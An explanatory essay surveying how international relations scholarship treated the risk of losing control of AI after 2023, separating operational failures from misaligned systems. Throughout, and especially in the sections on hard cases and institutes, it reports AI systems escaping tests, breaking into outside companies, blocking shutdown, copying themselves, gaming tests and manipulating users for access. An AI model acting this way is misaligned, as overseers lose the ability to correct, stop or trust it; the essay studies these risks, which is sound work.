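# How international relations scholarship took up the risk of losing control of AI after 2023

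## What international relations scholars study, and how they treated AI before 2023

International relations is the academic study of how states and other powers deal with one another, including how they trade, bargain, form alliances and go to war. Security studies is the part of it concerned with war and survival. The discipline took shape in the early twentieth century, when scholars wanted to explain the causes of war, and war between great powers has remained one of its main subjects. Since 2023 some of its scholars have also studied the risk that people might lose control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system whose actions matter. Before 2023 the discipline treated AI mainly as something states might use to grow richer or fight better.

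### Four schools and a shared vocabulary

International relations has no single theory. Its scholars fall into schools that attribute the same events to different causes. McGlinchey (2022), in *Introducing the Major International Relations Theories*, compares the theories to maps, which leave out whatever the mapmaker thinks the traveller doesn't need.

Realists start their analysis with the state, which has no higher authority to turn to for help. Each state must therefore secure its own survival, and realists expect it to distrust promises and to worry whenever a rival gains more from a bargain than it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* traces this outlook to Thucydides, the Greek historian who attributed the war between Athens and Sparta to Spartan fear of growing Athenian power.

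Liberals agree that the world has no government but think states can do well by cooperating. They argue that trade leaves both sides better off, that organisations such as the United Nations give governments somewhere to settle disputes, and that democracies do not go to war with each other.

Constructivists hold that interests, enmities and even the state itself rest on shared ideas, which people can change. Alexander Wendt expressed this view in the well-known phrase "anarchy is what states make of it".

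Critical scholars are a loose group of Marxist, feminist, postcolonial and poststructuralist writers who ask whom accepted ideas serve and who usually want a different order. Carol Cohn, for example, studied American defence intellectuals and argued in 1987 that the sexualised language they used about nuclear weapons hid what the weapons would do to people.

All four schools theorize about people and the groups they form, and none has an obvious place for a machine that acts on its own.

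The schools share some terms, including anarchy, which means the absence of any authority above states, not disorder. When Athens demanded the surrender of the small island of Melos in 416 BCE, the Melians could appeal to justice, the gods and their Spartan allies, but no court could make the Athenians withdraw. States still trade, negotiate and mostly follow common rules under anarchy, which is why Hedley Bull, an influential theorist of the 1970s, wrote of an "anarchical society".

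Anarchy creates the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, gives the example of poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared what France was doing with gas, and both sides suffered more without either gaining a significant military advantage.

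Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack. A state can do it by denial, making the attack likely to fail, or by punishment, threatening harm that would outweigh the attacker's gains. A submarine with nuclear missiles deters by punishment, because its crew can survive a first strike and retaliate, even though they cannot protect the cities at home.

The remaining terms come from AI research. Narrow AI does one kind of task. AlphaGo, for example, beat the world's best players of the board game Go but could do nothing else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people, so one system might both draft a treaty and write the software for verifying it. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple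 Risk of an AI Race* that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

A system is misaligned when it pursues goals its makers did not intend. In 2016 the company OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. The program learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. The more serious worry is about a system capable enough to do the same sort of thing in the real world and to resist correction.

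### Narrow AI in the hands of states

Security studies first treated AI as a question about power. In 2016 Kareem Ayoub, then a doctoral researcher at Oxford, and the political psychologist Kenneth Payne argued in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* that AI would soon change how states make strategy and would upset existing balances of power, but they left open whose power would grow. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, addressed this question by arguing that AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile. Such a general-purpose technology benefits the organisation that works out how to use it, which may not be the one that invented it. For example, the British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and used it to launch spotter planes for battleships, while the Americans and the Japanese turned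 it into a floating airfield and changed naval war.

Horowitz declined to predict whether AI would narrow or widen the gaps between states, because nobody yet knew what it would take to develop useful military AI. If it grew out of commercial products, it would spread quickly and early movers would lose their lead. If it needed specialised defence research, or computing power that only the richest states could afford, the most powerful states would extend their lead.

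Payne (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence: A Revolution in Strategic Affairs?*, asked whether AI changed the nature of strategy, and compared it with nuclear weapons. Robert Jervis, a leading theorist of the nuclear age, had called nuclear weapons revolutionary because two states that can each retaliate after a first strike are both vulnerable to destruction, whoever is winning on the battlefield. Payne argued that AI would change strategy more than nuclear weapons had. People still decided whether to use nuclear weapons, and they brought to that decision the same fears and misjudgements they had always brought to war. With AI, systems that do not reason as people do would make some of the decisions.

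Some of the article's practical forecasts were bold. Payne thought a small edge in the quality of AI might be decisive, because a slightly faster and more accurate system could win engagement after engagement. He expected attackers to gain more than defenders. He also thought swarms of underwater robots might make it harder to hide the submarines on which retaliation depends.

By the end of the decade officials and journalists were calling all this an "AI arms race", a label that Scharre argued was wrong in a 2021 article. He used Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, which requires military spending to grow by more than 10 per cent a year, against a historical norm of 4 to 5. One estimate put American defence spending on AI in the 2020 fiscal year at $5 billion, roughly 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. This part of his argument depends on Wallace's definition, and the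 spending figure leaves out private investment, which was much larger, though Scharre points out that it was mostly not for weapons.

Scharre's more durable argument, which does not depend on the spending figures, is that states building military AI are in a security dilemma that can hurt them in two ways. One is speed. If a rival automates decisions to make them faster, a military has reason to automate more of its own, and the rival then has reason to do the same, until battle moves too fast for people to direct. Something similar has happened in finance, where automated trading has contributed to "flash crashes". Regulators responded with circuit breakers that pause trading. Under anarchy, states have no regulator, so they would have to agree on a circuit breaker among themselves.

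The other way is through haste, because militaries that fear falling behind may put systems into service before they have finished testing them. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash, killing 19 people.

Mistakes of this kind would do the most damage with nuclear weapons, which James Johnson made a speciality. In *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* (2020), Johnson worried less about computers launching missiles than about officers believing what computers tell them. Psychologists call this tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself automation bias, and keeping a human "in the loop" does not seem to cure it. US Army investigators found it among the American Patriot missile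 crews who fired on friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. Johnson also thought that authoritarian governments might find automation attractive because it keeps the nuclear arsenal in fewer hands. *Artificial Intelligence: A Threat to Strategic Stability* added that where nuclear and non-nuclear forces are mixed together, AI-enhanced conventional weapons can unintentionally threaten the nuclear ones and cause a limited war to escalate. Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb* followed in 2023, and a reviewer for the Arms Control Association called it the first comprehensive attempt to work out what AI means for nuclear stability.

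### What these writers did with AGI

Security scholars knew of the warnings about superintelligence. Horowitz cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the best-known case that a superintelligent system might take over the world, and even eliminate humanity as a side effect of its programming. Horowitz then sets the possibility aside, arguing that narrow applications were most likely to affect militaries over the next two decades and that experts could not agree whether AI beyond human abilities was fairly close or hundreds of years off. Surveys suggested that only half of AI researchers expected a machine to be able to write a bestselling book by 2049.

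Johnson dealt with general AI in a footnote, reporting that most researchers thought it was at least several decades away, "if at all". The main text attributed the fear that AI would surpass human intelligence to "alarmists". Scharre did write about losing human control, but the machines in the article were fast or badly tested, and none had aims of its own.

Payne came closest to discussing the loss of control of AI. The 2018 article mentions an AGI "with incompatible goals of its own" but calls it a distant spectre. Payne treats it as an extreme case of a problem every government knows, in which a subordinate does not do what the principal wanted. Elsewhere, the article describes how a small lead in AI could accelerate, possibly towards superintelligence, and how rivals would run great risks to stop the leader from dominating them. The danger in that scenario comes from the frightened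 rivals rather than from the AI itself.

Rendall and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the scholarship of these years had focused "overwhelmingly" on narrow AI in the hands of states, and the texts support this. Horowitz, Payne and Johnson argued, or accepted from AI researchers, that a misaligned AGI was a long way off. They did not argue that it was impossible or harmless, so their objection would hold only while forecasts still placed AGI in the distant future.

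Scholars of global catastrophic risk, meaning disasters that kill on a vast scale across several regions of the world, did take misalignment seriously. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) describe how these scholars had long feared AI systems that nobody could properly control or align with human values, but usually pictured them coming out of civilian laboratories. With few exceptions, they paid little attention to what armed forces were doing with AI, so the two groups of scholars seldom had contact even though they worked on related problems.

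A few people did belong to both groups. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, warned in a 2018 report that militaries pursuing technological superiority could lose control of what they built. Nathan Sears was developing a theory of security centred on the survival of humanity. Maurizio Tinnirello applied realist theory to AI and global hegemony in 2019, but his chapter appeared in a volume on AI safety, where few international relations scholars would have come across it.

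### ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text in ordinary language, on 30 November 2022. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, called on laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. It also asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

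The Future of Life Institute had already published an open letter about AI in 2015, and security scholars noticed it. Scharre's article, for example, opens with it. That letter was about autonomous weapons and an arms race among military powers, subjects the discipline already studied. The warnings of 2023 were about the technology itself, and several things probably helped them get the attention that Bostrom's book had not.

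Probably most important, ChatGPT weakened the argument that advanced AI was a distant prospect. A single program could now draft a letter, explain a contract and produce working computer code, so "narrow" no longer described it well, and any professor with a web browser could try it. Forecasts also shortened. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and they note that estimates of the time until AGI have fallen quickly since.

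The signatures also mattered because they showed that people building the systems shared a fear that had been easy to leave to philosophers as a thought experiment. A sceptic could reply that these developers had something to gain from making their products sound powerful. The comparison with nuclear war also linked the fear to the subject that security studies had spent most of its history on.

In November 2023 Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that named problems of control among the risks of advanced AI. Scholars who study what states say to one another now had a diplomatic text on the subject. By 2025 the subject was respectable enough for two established institutions, Perry World House and RAND, to commission a collection of papers on it, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International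 Security* (2025).

Even so, Scharre told TIME that worrying about accidents with powerful AI was still a minority position in the national-security community, which "tends to prioritize staying ahead of competitors".

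## Two meanings of loss of control in security writing

The accidents that worried Scharre and the takeover that Bostrom described are both called loss of control, but they have different causes. Operational loss of control comes from error, speed, complexity or over-delegation rather than from any goal of the system's own. The American Patriot crews in Iraq lost control in this way when they relied on a machine that had misidentified friendly aircraft. Misaligned-AI loss of control happens because a capable system pursues goals its makers did not intend and resists correction. OpenAI's boat-racing program had an unintended goal but could not resist correction, so its makers could stop it and change the reward.

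### What the difference changes

After an operational failure, investigators can usually trace the harm to people, though not always to the system's operators. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of accidents with military software, puts much of the responsibility on the senior procurement officials and defence contractors who decided how to develop it, and whose choices "set end-users up to fail". If a misaligned system did harm, someone would still be responsible for building or deploying it. But investigators might not find a bad order or a misread screen, because the system would have acted on an aim it acquired in training, perhaps without its makers' knowledge.

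A misaligned AI system that understood its situation would have a reason to prevent its operators from shutting it down or retraining it, even without any fear of death, because it wouldn't achieve its present goal afterwards. A faulty radar doesn't resist repair. An automated weapon may act too fast for anyone to intervene, but it isn't trying to prevent intervention.

Switching off a malfunctioning weapon stops it from firing again, although a war it has started may continue. But operators may be unable to switch off a misaligned AI system. If it has copied itself to computers elsewhere, unplugging one machine won't stop it.

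Engineers and officers deal with operational failures by testing more, slowing procedures and training operators to question the machine's output. Rival militaries can also set up hotlines. Testing helps less against a misaligned system, which may detect a test and behave well until it is over. The laboratory then needs ways to shape and inspect the system's goals, or it must restrict what the system can access or decide not to build it. Some scholars have also asked whether threats could deter such a system.

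### Danzig and the military accident

The operational sense came first in security writing. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research noted in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) that the debate about autonomous weapons had concentrated on who is responsible for a machine's attacks. It asked governments to also consider weapons that fail in ways nobody anticipated.

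Richard Danzig, the former US Navy Secretary, extended this worry from weapons to military technology in general, including synthetic biology. His report *Technology Roulette* (2018), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has "loss of control" in its subtitle. Danzig accepted that the United States has good reasons to seek technological superiority but argued that superiority will not make it secure. Because new military technologies are complex and opaque and interact with one another, he expected them to lead to accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects", meaning unplanned behaviour that arises when many parts interact.

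Danzig argued that deterrence, the usual justification for superiority, "is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents". Threatening retaliation doesn't make a virus less likely to leak from a laboratory. Inventions also spread, often to states with lower safety standards and less money to meet them, so a country that keeps inventing powerful things becomes more exposed to other people's mistakes.

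Danzig thought the standard reassurance that a human would remain in the loop offered "little and declining" benefit. Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018) summarised his argument as being that by the time a decision reaches the human operator, it is probably too late. The operator often sees only what the machine has already gathered and sorted. Danzig wanted designers to build in safeguards from the start and the Pentagon to plan for accidents as seriously as it plans for attacks. He also wanted the United States to help its opponents keep control of their own systems, through shared reporting, common contingency plans and treaties.

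This advice suits accidents, because even enemies want their own machines to work properly. It suits sabotage less well, because a hostile person causes it. Nothing on Danzig's list involves a hostile machine, so a reader could accept the whole report and still think Bostrom's fears absurd.

### Misaligned AI enters the policy report

By 2025 think tanks were writing about misaligned AI in the same format they used for other threats. In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a research institute with long ties to the US military, published *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. They write that AGI might give one country a sudden "wonder weapon", shift the balance of national power more gradually, help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, become an actor itself, or cause instability as states compete for it. Under the fourth heading, "artificial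 entities with agency", they consider a system that acts beyond human control and might resist being turned off. James Fearon, a political scientist, has responded to this problem in the context of nuclear deterrence.

Mitre and Predd put the fourth problem on a list that officials would have to work through, alongside problems officials already recognised, but did not argue that it was likely. The same heading also covers people who come to rely so heavily on AGI that they lose the ability to decide for themselves. That could happen with a perfectly obedient system, so the fourth problem includes some over-delegation as well as misalignment.

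Definitions of loss of control in this period tended not to specify its cause. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), also from RAND, described it as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 covered both systems that subvert shutdown mechanisms and systems that merely operate beyond their intended scope.

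In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research reviewed definitions of loss of control and found no agreement. Some required superintelligence, and others required only a sufficiently capable machine. The definition in the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act leaves open whether people can regain control, while the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey by an international panel of experts, describes a situation with no clear path to regaining it. Usage in older industries did not help, since "loss of control" in car safety can mean a skid.

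Stix and colleagues proposed to sort events by how bad they are. They took 12 scenarios from the literature and plotted them on two axes. Severity measures how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence measures how hard it is to interrupt the course of the harm. From the plot they derived three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, is fairly easy to contain, and falls below the economic threshold that US agencies use for a national-level event.
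- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but possible, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as an event can be, as with human extinction.

The scheme lets officials acknowledge a real incident without treating it as the end of the world, but it has two weaknesses as a measure. Stix and colleagues used economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence, so the axes are less independent than they look. They also left out human disempowerment as too uncertain, although a future in which people survive but no longer govern themselves is an obvious subject for scholars of power.

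The degrees also do not depend on what caused the loss of control. A software error that started a large war would rank far above a scheming system caught on its first day, though developers would learn far more about misalignment from the scheming system. Stix and colleagues deal with cause separately. They expect society to drift into a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and capability to cause a catastrophe. The trigger might be misalignment or what they call a "pure malfunction", so solving the alignment problem would not be enough to prevent one.

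Their main remedy is to limit where a system works, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. This helps in both cases, because a system that cannot open a valve will not open it by mistake or on purpose. But the *Playbook* adds that advanced systems may manipulate their users into granting more access, so the limits hold only if the person who controls the permissions resists that manipulation.

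The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, adapted a method from intelligence work, in which analysts list the steps an enemy would probably take before a war, such as moving fuel to the border, and watch for them. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists seven such indicators for AI: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, the pursuit of goals that worked in training but do harm elsewhere, and gradual drift from alignment. Its warning scale runs from level 0, at which nobody has observed any of these, to level 5, at which corrective measures no longer work and harm occurs at scale. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research, and level 2 begins with isolated incidents in systems that people use.

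Most of the seven indicators concern misaligned AI. However, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues support their claim that the risk is not speculative by pointing to accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, where operators could no longer intervene in complex systems. Those accidents are good evidence for operational loss of control but not for scheming, because the machines involved had no intentions to hide. The report has better evidence for scheming in experiments where AI systems rewrote their own instructions to preserve their goals, copied themselves to outside servers or got round shutdown mechanisms. These experiments bear directly on misalignment, though they may not show how often such behaviour would occur outside set-ups designed to provoke it.

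CNAS returned to the subject eight years after Danzig with *Sovereign Agents*, by Ben Hayum with Janet Egan and Caleb Withers. Euronews covered the report on 4 November 2026 in *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026). A blog post from the same day, *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), said CNAS had published the report the previous week, which probably means the end of October. An AI system wrote the post, so its detailed summary of the report calls for some caution.

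According to that summary, CNAS distinguishes two kinds of AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) that operate outside human control. A "persistent" agent still has a fixed goal that it could finish, while a "sovereign" agent pursues its own survival indefinitely. To be minimally sovereign, an agent must be able to keep itself running on some computer and revise its own directives. Further abilities, such as acquiring resources, multiplying, resisting shutdown and improving itself, would make it harder to remove. CNAS writes that "if sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon."

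Danzig expected the American security establishment to lose control "on a number of occasions" and wanted it to recover each time. *Sovereign Agents* is subtitled "The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control", but its recommendations, as Hermes lists them, are fairly ordinary. It recommends that laboratories test for sovereign capabilities, that developers report incidents, and that Congress make people who release sovereign agents liable for the harm those agents cause. Its model for a joint public and private response is the group of companies and experts that fought the Conficker computer worm.

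### Hard cases

An automated escalation between two militaries is a hard case because every machine involved might work as designed. Suppose each side has a system that detects unusual activity and recommends higher readiness. One side holds an exercise, the other side's system recommends an alert, and the first side's system detects the alert and recommends one too. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, considers how AI might be used in crises like the one around Taiwan in May 2024, when China held large exercises. It warns that human control may not be enough if warnings arrive faster than people can understand them.

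This is operational loss of control, caused by speed and complexity. It still resists correction, because although either government could switch off its own system, neither wants to do so first. That reluctance comes from the security dilemma, so the remedy is an agreement between the governments, which better alignment of either system would not provide.

In the second case, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an AI error. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN on 18 September 2026 that this happened that spring, during the war with Iran. Schuler (2026) describes the sequence in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined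 public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

Aircraft took off and armed personnel prepared to board the ship, but officials called off the operation after they checked the underlying intelligence and found the chatbot's mistake. CNN based its account on four people familiar with the episode and could not establish what the ship was carrying. One of the four said the report "almost started a war", a judgement about what would have followed a boarding. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

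The incident meets every test for operational loss of control. The chatbot made an error, people passed it on, and nothing resisted when officials checked. The report's familiar format seems to have made the error more convincing, which is the automation bias Johnson had described. Here, the second use of AI also disguised the first. The incident also counts a little against Danzig's pessimism about humans in the loop. Humans stopped the operation because they still had time and could look at the original intelligence, but they might have neither advantage in an automated escalation.

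The incident at OpenAI is harder to classify. In July 2026, an agent running on two of the company's models left its testing environment during a cybersecurity test, went unnoticed on the internet for days and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reported that Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found its models had broken into three outside organisations.

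The agent acted competently in the break-in, unlike the confused chatbot, but nobody at OpenAI had ordered or authorised what it did. *How AI Could Go*, an article about accidents with military AI, describes a similar problem, a failure of "specification", in which a system pursues an aim slightly different from the one its designers or users intended and so does things they did not expect. The boat-racing program's failure in its game was of the same kind.

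Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, points out in *On the Loose* that the agents did not try to survive. They kept running on OpenAI's own computers and made no attempt to copy themselves or find replacements, so someone could have shut them down, although for several days nobody knew there was a reason to. Ball calls them rogue but not sovereign. They went beyond what their makers intended but showed no resistance to correction, so they met only one of the two conditions for misaligned-AI loss of control. The episode is also hard to place on IST's warning scale, since it began in a controlled test and did its damage in another company's working systems.

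### Whether the two senses lie on one scale

Several differences between the two senses are matters of degree. A system's goal can be slightly or badly wrong, and the system can be too weak to resist correction, able to resist for an hour, or able to resist permanently. The OpenAI agents fall somewhere between the boat-racing program and the system Bostrom feared. Over-delegation can also lead to loss of control of a misaligned AI, because a badly aligned system does the most harm where people have given it the most access. Haste can produce both kinds of loss of control, since a developer with no time to find ordinary faults probably has no time to find hidden goals.

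Even so, the remedies change at the point on the scale where a system begins to work against its overseers. Before that point, each successful test is some reason to trust the system, and each accident helps engineers prevent the next. After it, a good test result may mean only that the system knew it was being tested. A military skilled at managing operational failures could pass this point without noticing, because all its usual measures would show improvement.

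Deliberate release doesn't fit on the scale. Ball reports meeting people, some of them well-resourced, who say they intend to release self-sustaining agents. Such an agent might do exactly what its releaser wanted and still be impossible for anyone to stop. Ball also thinks that some sovereign agents could be law-abiding and useful. Strictly, "loss of control" refers only to whether people can stop a system, which is a separate question from whether it has the wrong goals.

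Writers who switch between the two meanings usually do so to support claims about one with evidence about the other. An early example came in 2023, when Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a thought experiment in which a simulated drone attacked its operator for keeping it from its targets. The scenario illustrated misalignment quite well, but for a few days people mistook it for a test result. DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone thought experiment* (2023) recounts the media frenzy that followed.

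*US v China* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times, begins with an OpenAI model's breach of Australian government servers and goes on to discuss an accidental war between the United States and China. It claims that the breach raised "for the first time" the prospect of hostile acts by AI with no political decision behind them. Danzig and Scharre had raised that prospect years earlier, and their arguments did not depend on an AI escaping containment. The incident in which American forces nearly boarded a ship would have been a much closer precedent.

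*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle 2026) goes in the opposite direction. It contrasts the ship incident, in which a chatbot misled the people directly supervising it, with what Biddle considers vague talk of rogue AI ending humanity. He is right that the ship incident received too little attention, but a chatbot's mistake about cargo is no evidence that capable agents will stay under control. He also compares the laboratories' incidents to a guided missile veering off course, which treats them as operational failures and leaves out that the agents found their own way to a target nobody had given them.

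Confusing the two meanings may lead governments to adopt the wrong safeguards. Biddle mentions proposed legislation in Congress that would require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems. Such a switch could have stopped the OpenAI agents once somebody noticed them, but it would not have helped in the case of the Chinese ship, because the chatbot had already finished its work when the aircraft took off.

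## How far the concern spread: journals, foreign-policy outlets and institutes

Counting uses of the phrase "loss of control" would exaggerate how far the concern has spread, because a writer can use the phrase and do little with the idea. A better measure is how much of the argument depends on the idea. Some texts only mention loss of control, while others give a reason for setting it aside, use it as a premise, or build theory on it.

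### Four levels of uptake

James Lacey's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), an essay in Small Wars Journal, predicts that AI will run the decisive early battles of wars after 2030, and that any military that keeps people in the loop will lose. Lacey expects AGI by 2035 at the latest. The essay addresses whether anyone could control such a system in only half a sentence, which begins "Assuming such superintelligent systems remain aligned". Lacey does not defend this assumption, although a military that had taken its people out of the loop would have nobody placed to notice if it were false.

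Jon Lindsay, who studies military technology at Georgia Tech, sets aside the risk of losing control of AI in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025). He puts the chance of AGI appearing by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. He points out that AI companies, defence contractors and procurement offices profit from belief in a coming superintelligence. He also finds contradictions in what believers write. Henry Kissinger and his co-authors, for example, expected AI both to determine world order and to destabilise it, and in logic anything follows from a contradiction. His deepest objection comes from the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that "computers don't give a damn". Lindsay takes this to mean that choosing goals and weighing values will remain human work.

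The charge of contradiction is weak because a technology can both strengthen whoever controls it and unsettle everyone else. The point about profit is a good reason to check the claims, but it does not refute them. Haugeland's objection is more serious, but Lindsay directs it at a single system that surpasses people in every area. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were not such a system, yet they went unnoticed for days.

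In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published Gordon Goldstein's *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*. Goldstein takes it as given that companies are releasing technologies that can evade human control, and asks who should act. His evidence comes from the developers and from people who test their models. In one stress test, OpenAI's o3 model wrote code to block an attempt to shut it down. Because he thinks Washington will be deadlocked for years, he wants the leading companies to agree on common tests and pay for an independent research centre. Only half of his "crisis of control" concerns misaligned AI, and the rest concerns malicious people who use obedient AI to make weapons.

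*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a preprint (a paper posted before journal review), goes further by proposing a theory. It calculates expected harm by multiplying the probability that somebody deploys a misaligned system by the harm to expect if they do, so a conflict that doubled both would quadruple the expected harm. The paper hypothesizes that conflicts short of great-power war raise both. States in such conflicts would be more likely to deploy systems they cannot reliably control, and to give them dangerous access where people would struggle to detect or repair a failure. Scholars could test parts of this, for instance by comparing how carefully armed forces vet software in war and in peace.

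These levels rank texts by how large a part the idea plays in them, not by their quality. Lindsay, for example, gives more thought to why AGI will not arrive than Goldstein gives to why control will fail.

### The journals

As of December 2026, a single web search for each journal found no articles on loss of control in *International Security* or *Security Studies*, two of the most respected journals in the study of war. This is only weak evidence that they published none, since a single search can miss an article with an unexpected title. The searches did not cover the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, *International Affairs*, the *European Journal of International Relations* or the *Review of International Studies*. Two other journals had touched on the subject before ChatGPT. Horowitz's 2018 article in the *Texas National Security Review* set superintelligence aside as too distant, and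 Payne's article in *Survival* mentioned an AGI with goals of its own.

Scholars have continued to publish on AI and war, often with present-day systems in mind. Erskine and Miller (2026) introduce a special issue on how AI might influence a government's decision to go to war, and they say they focus on existing technologies. That choice is of some interest because Steven Miller has long edited *International Security*, but it is a decision about scope and need not reflect any view on how near AGI is.

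Rendall and colleagues' description of the discipline's attention to narrow AI as "overwhelming" was a judgement rather than a count. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky has also remarked on his field's silence. Rendall and colleagues' own article, on the dangers of racing to superintelligence, was still a preprint in October 2026. Its footnotes give some idea of where the literature on misalignment appears. They cite philosophy journals, the journal *AI & Society*, reports from research institutes and posts on the blog LessWrong. They also cite "The Danger of Runaway AI", which a political science journal, the *Journal of Democracy*, published in 2023. It was written by Tom Davidson, who worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. Another footnote cites a 2024 article on the "ASI control problem" (ASI is artificial superintelligence) by Daniel Deudney, a prominent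 theorist of international relations, and Devanshu Singh, published in *Isonomia Quarterly*, a small online publication.

One recent preprint on AI and world politics takes a different direction. *AI, Geopolitics, and National Security* (2026), a draft book chapter, argues that rivalry in AI depends on who controls chips and data centres and who gets institutions to use the technology.

### Foreign Affairs and other magazines

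*Foreign Affairs*, the magazine of the Council on Foreign Relations, took up the subject within months of the 2023 warnings. In August 2023 it published "The AI Power Paradox" by Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs a risk consultancy, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. They expected developers to build systems soon that could improve themselves. They argued that governments could not govern AI without involving the companies, and they proposed new international bodies, including one modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In October the magazine published an essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison of Harvard, who urged the United States and China to begin talks on AI arms control. In both essays, the possibility that people might lose control of AI is part of the reason for building institutions.

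*Foreign Affairs* also covered competition with China from the start, publishing Paul Scharre's "America Can Win the AI Race" in April 2023. By 2025 the race was the usual frame, at least in the essays that informed a conference at Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for global affairs. The conference report, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (Henry and Shattuck 2025), cites four *Foreign Affairs* essays from January to July 2025 with "race" in the title, including "What If China Wins the AI Race?" and "The Real AI Race". A conference about competition would naturally select such essays, so the list does not show how common the frame was in the magazine as a whole.

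That September, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published "The Cost of the AGI Delusion" there, arguing that the pursuit of superintelligence distracts the United States from using the AI it already has. In 2026 Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman treated superintelligence as one of several futures to plan for. Its authors came to discuss AGI more often as a prize, a distraction or a scenario, so the magazine's attention to the risk of losing control did not grow steadily from year to year.

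The escape of OpenAI's agents made control a subject in its own right again. The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026) appeared in August, little more than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. It describes a "gang" of agents that left their laboratory to steal an answer key, complains that hardly anyone treated this as a scandal, and calls for stronger federal oversight. The magazine could report an actual incident, whereas earlier writers had relied on forecasts and open letters.

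### The institutes

Think tanks could commission work on AGI without waiting for scholars to propose it. The Aspen Strategy Group, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, turned to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He wrote *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* for its collection *Intelligent Defense* soon after OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024. He lists "loss of human control to rogue AIs" as one of four threats. The others are adversaries who use AI for mass destruction, machines that manipulate voters, and a person or state that gains enough power from superintelligence to escape the law.

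Bengio expects a rogue system to do more than resist shutdown. It might use persuasion, threats or cyberattacks to bring people over to its side. Once robots reduced its dependence on human labour, it might try to get rid of humans, who could still threaten it.

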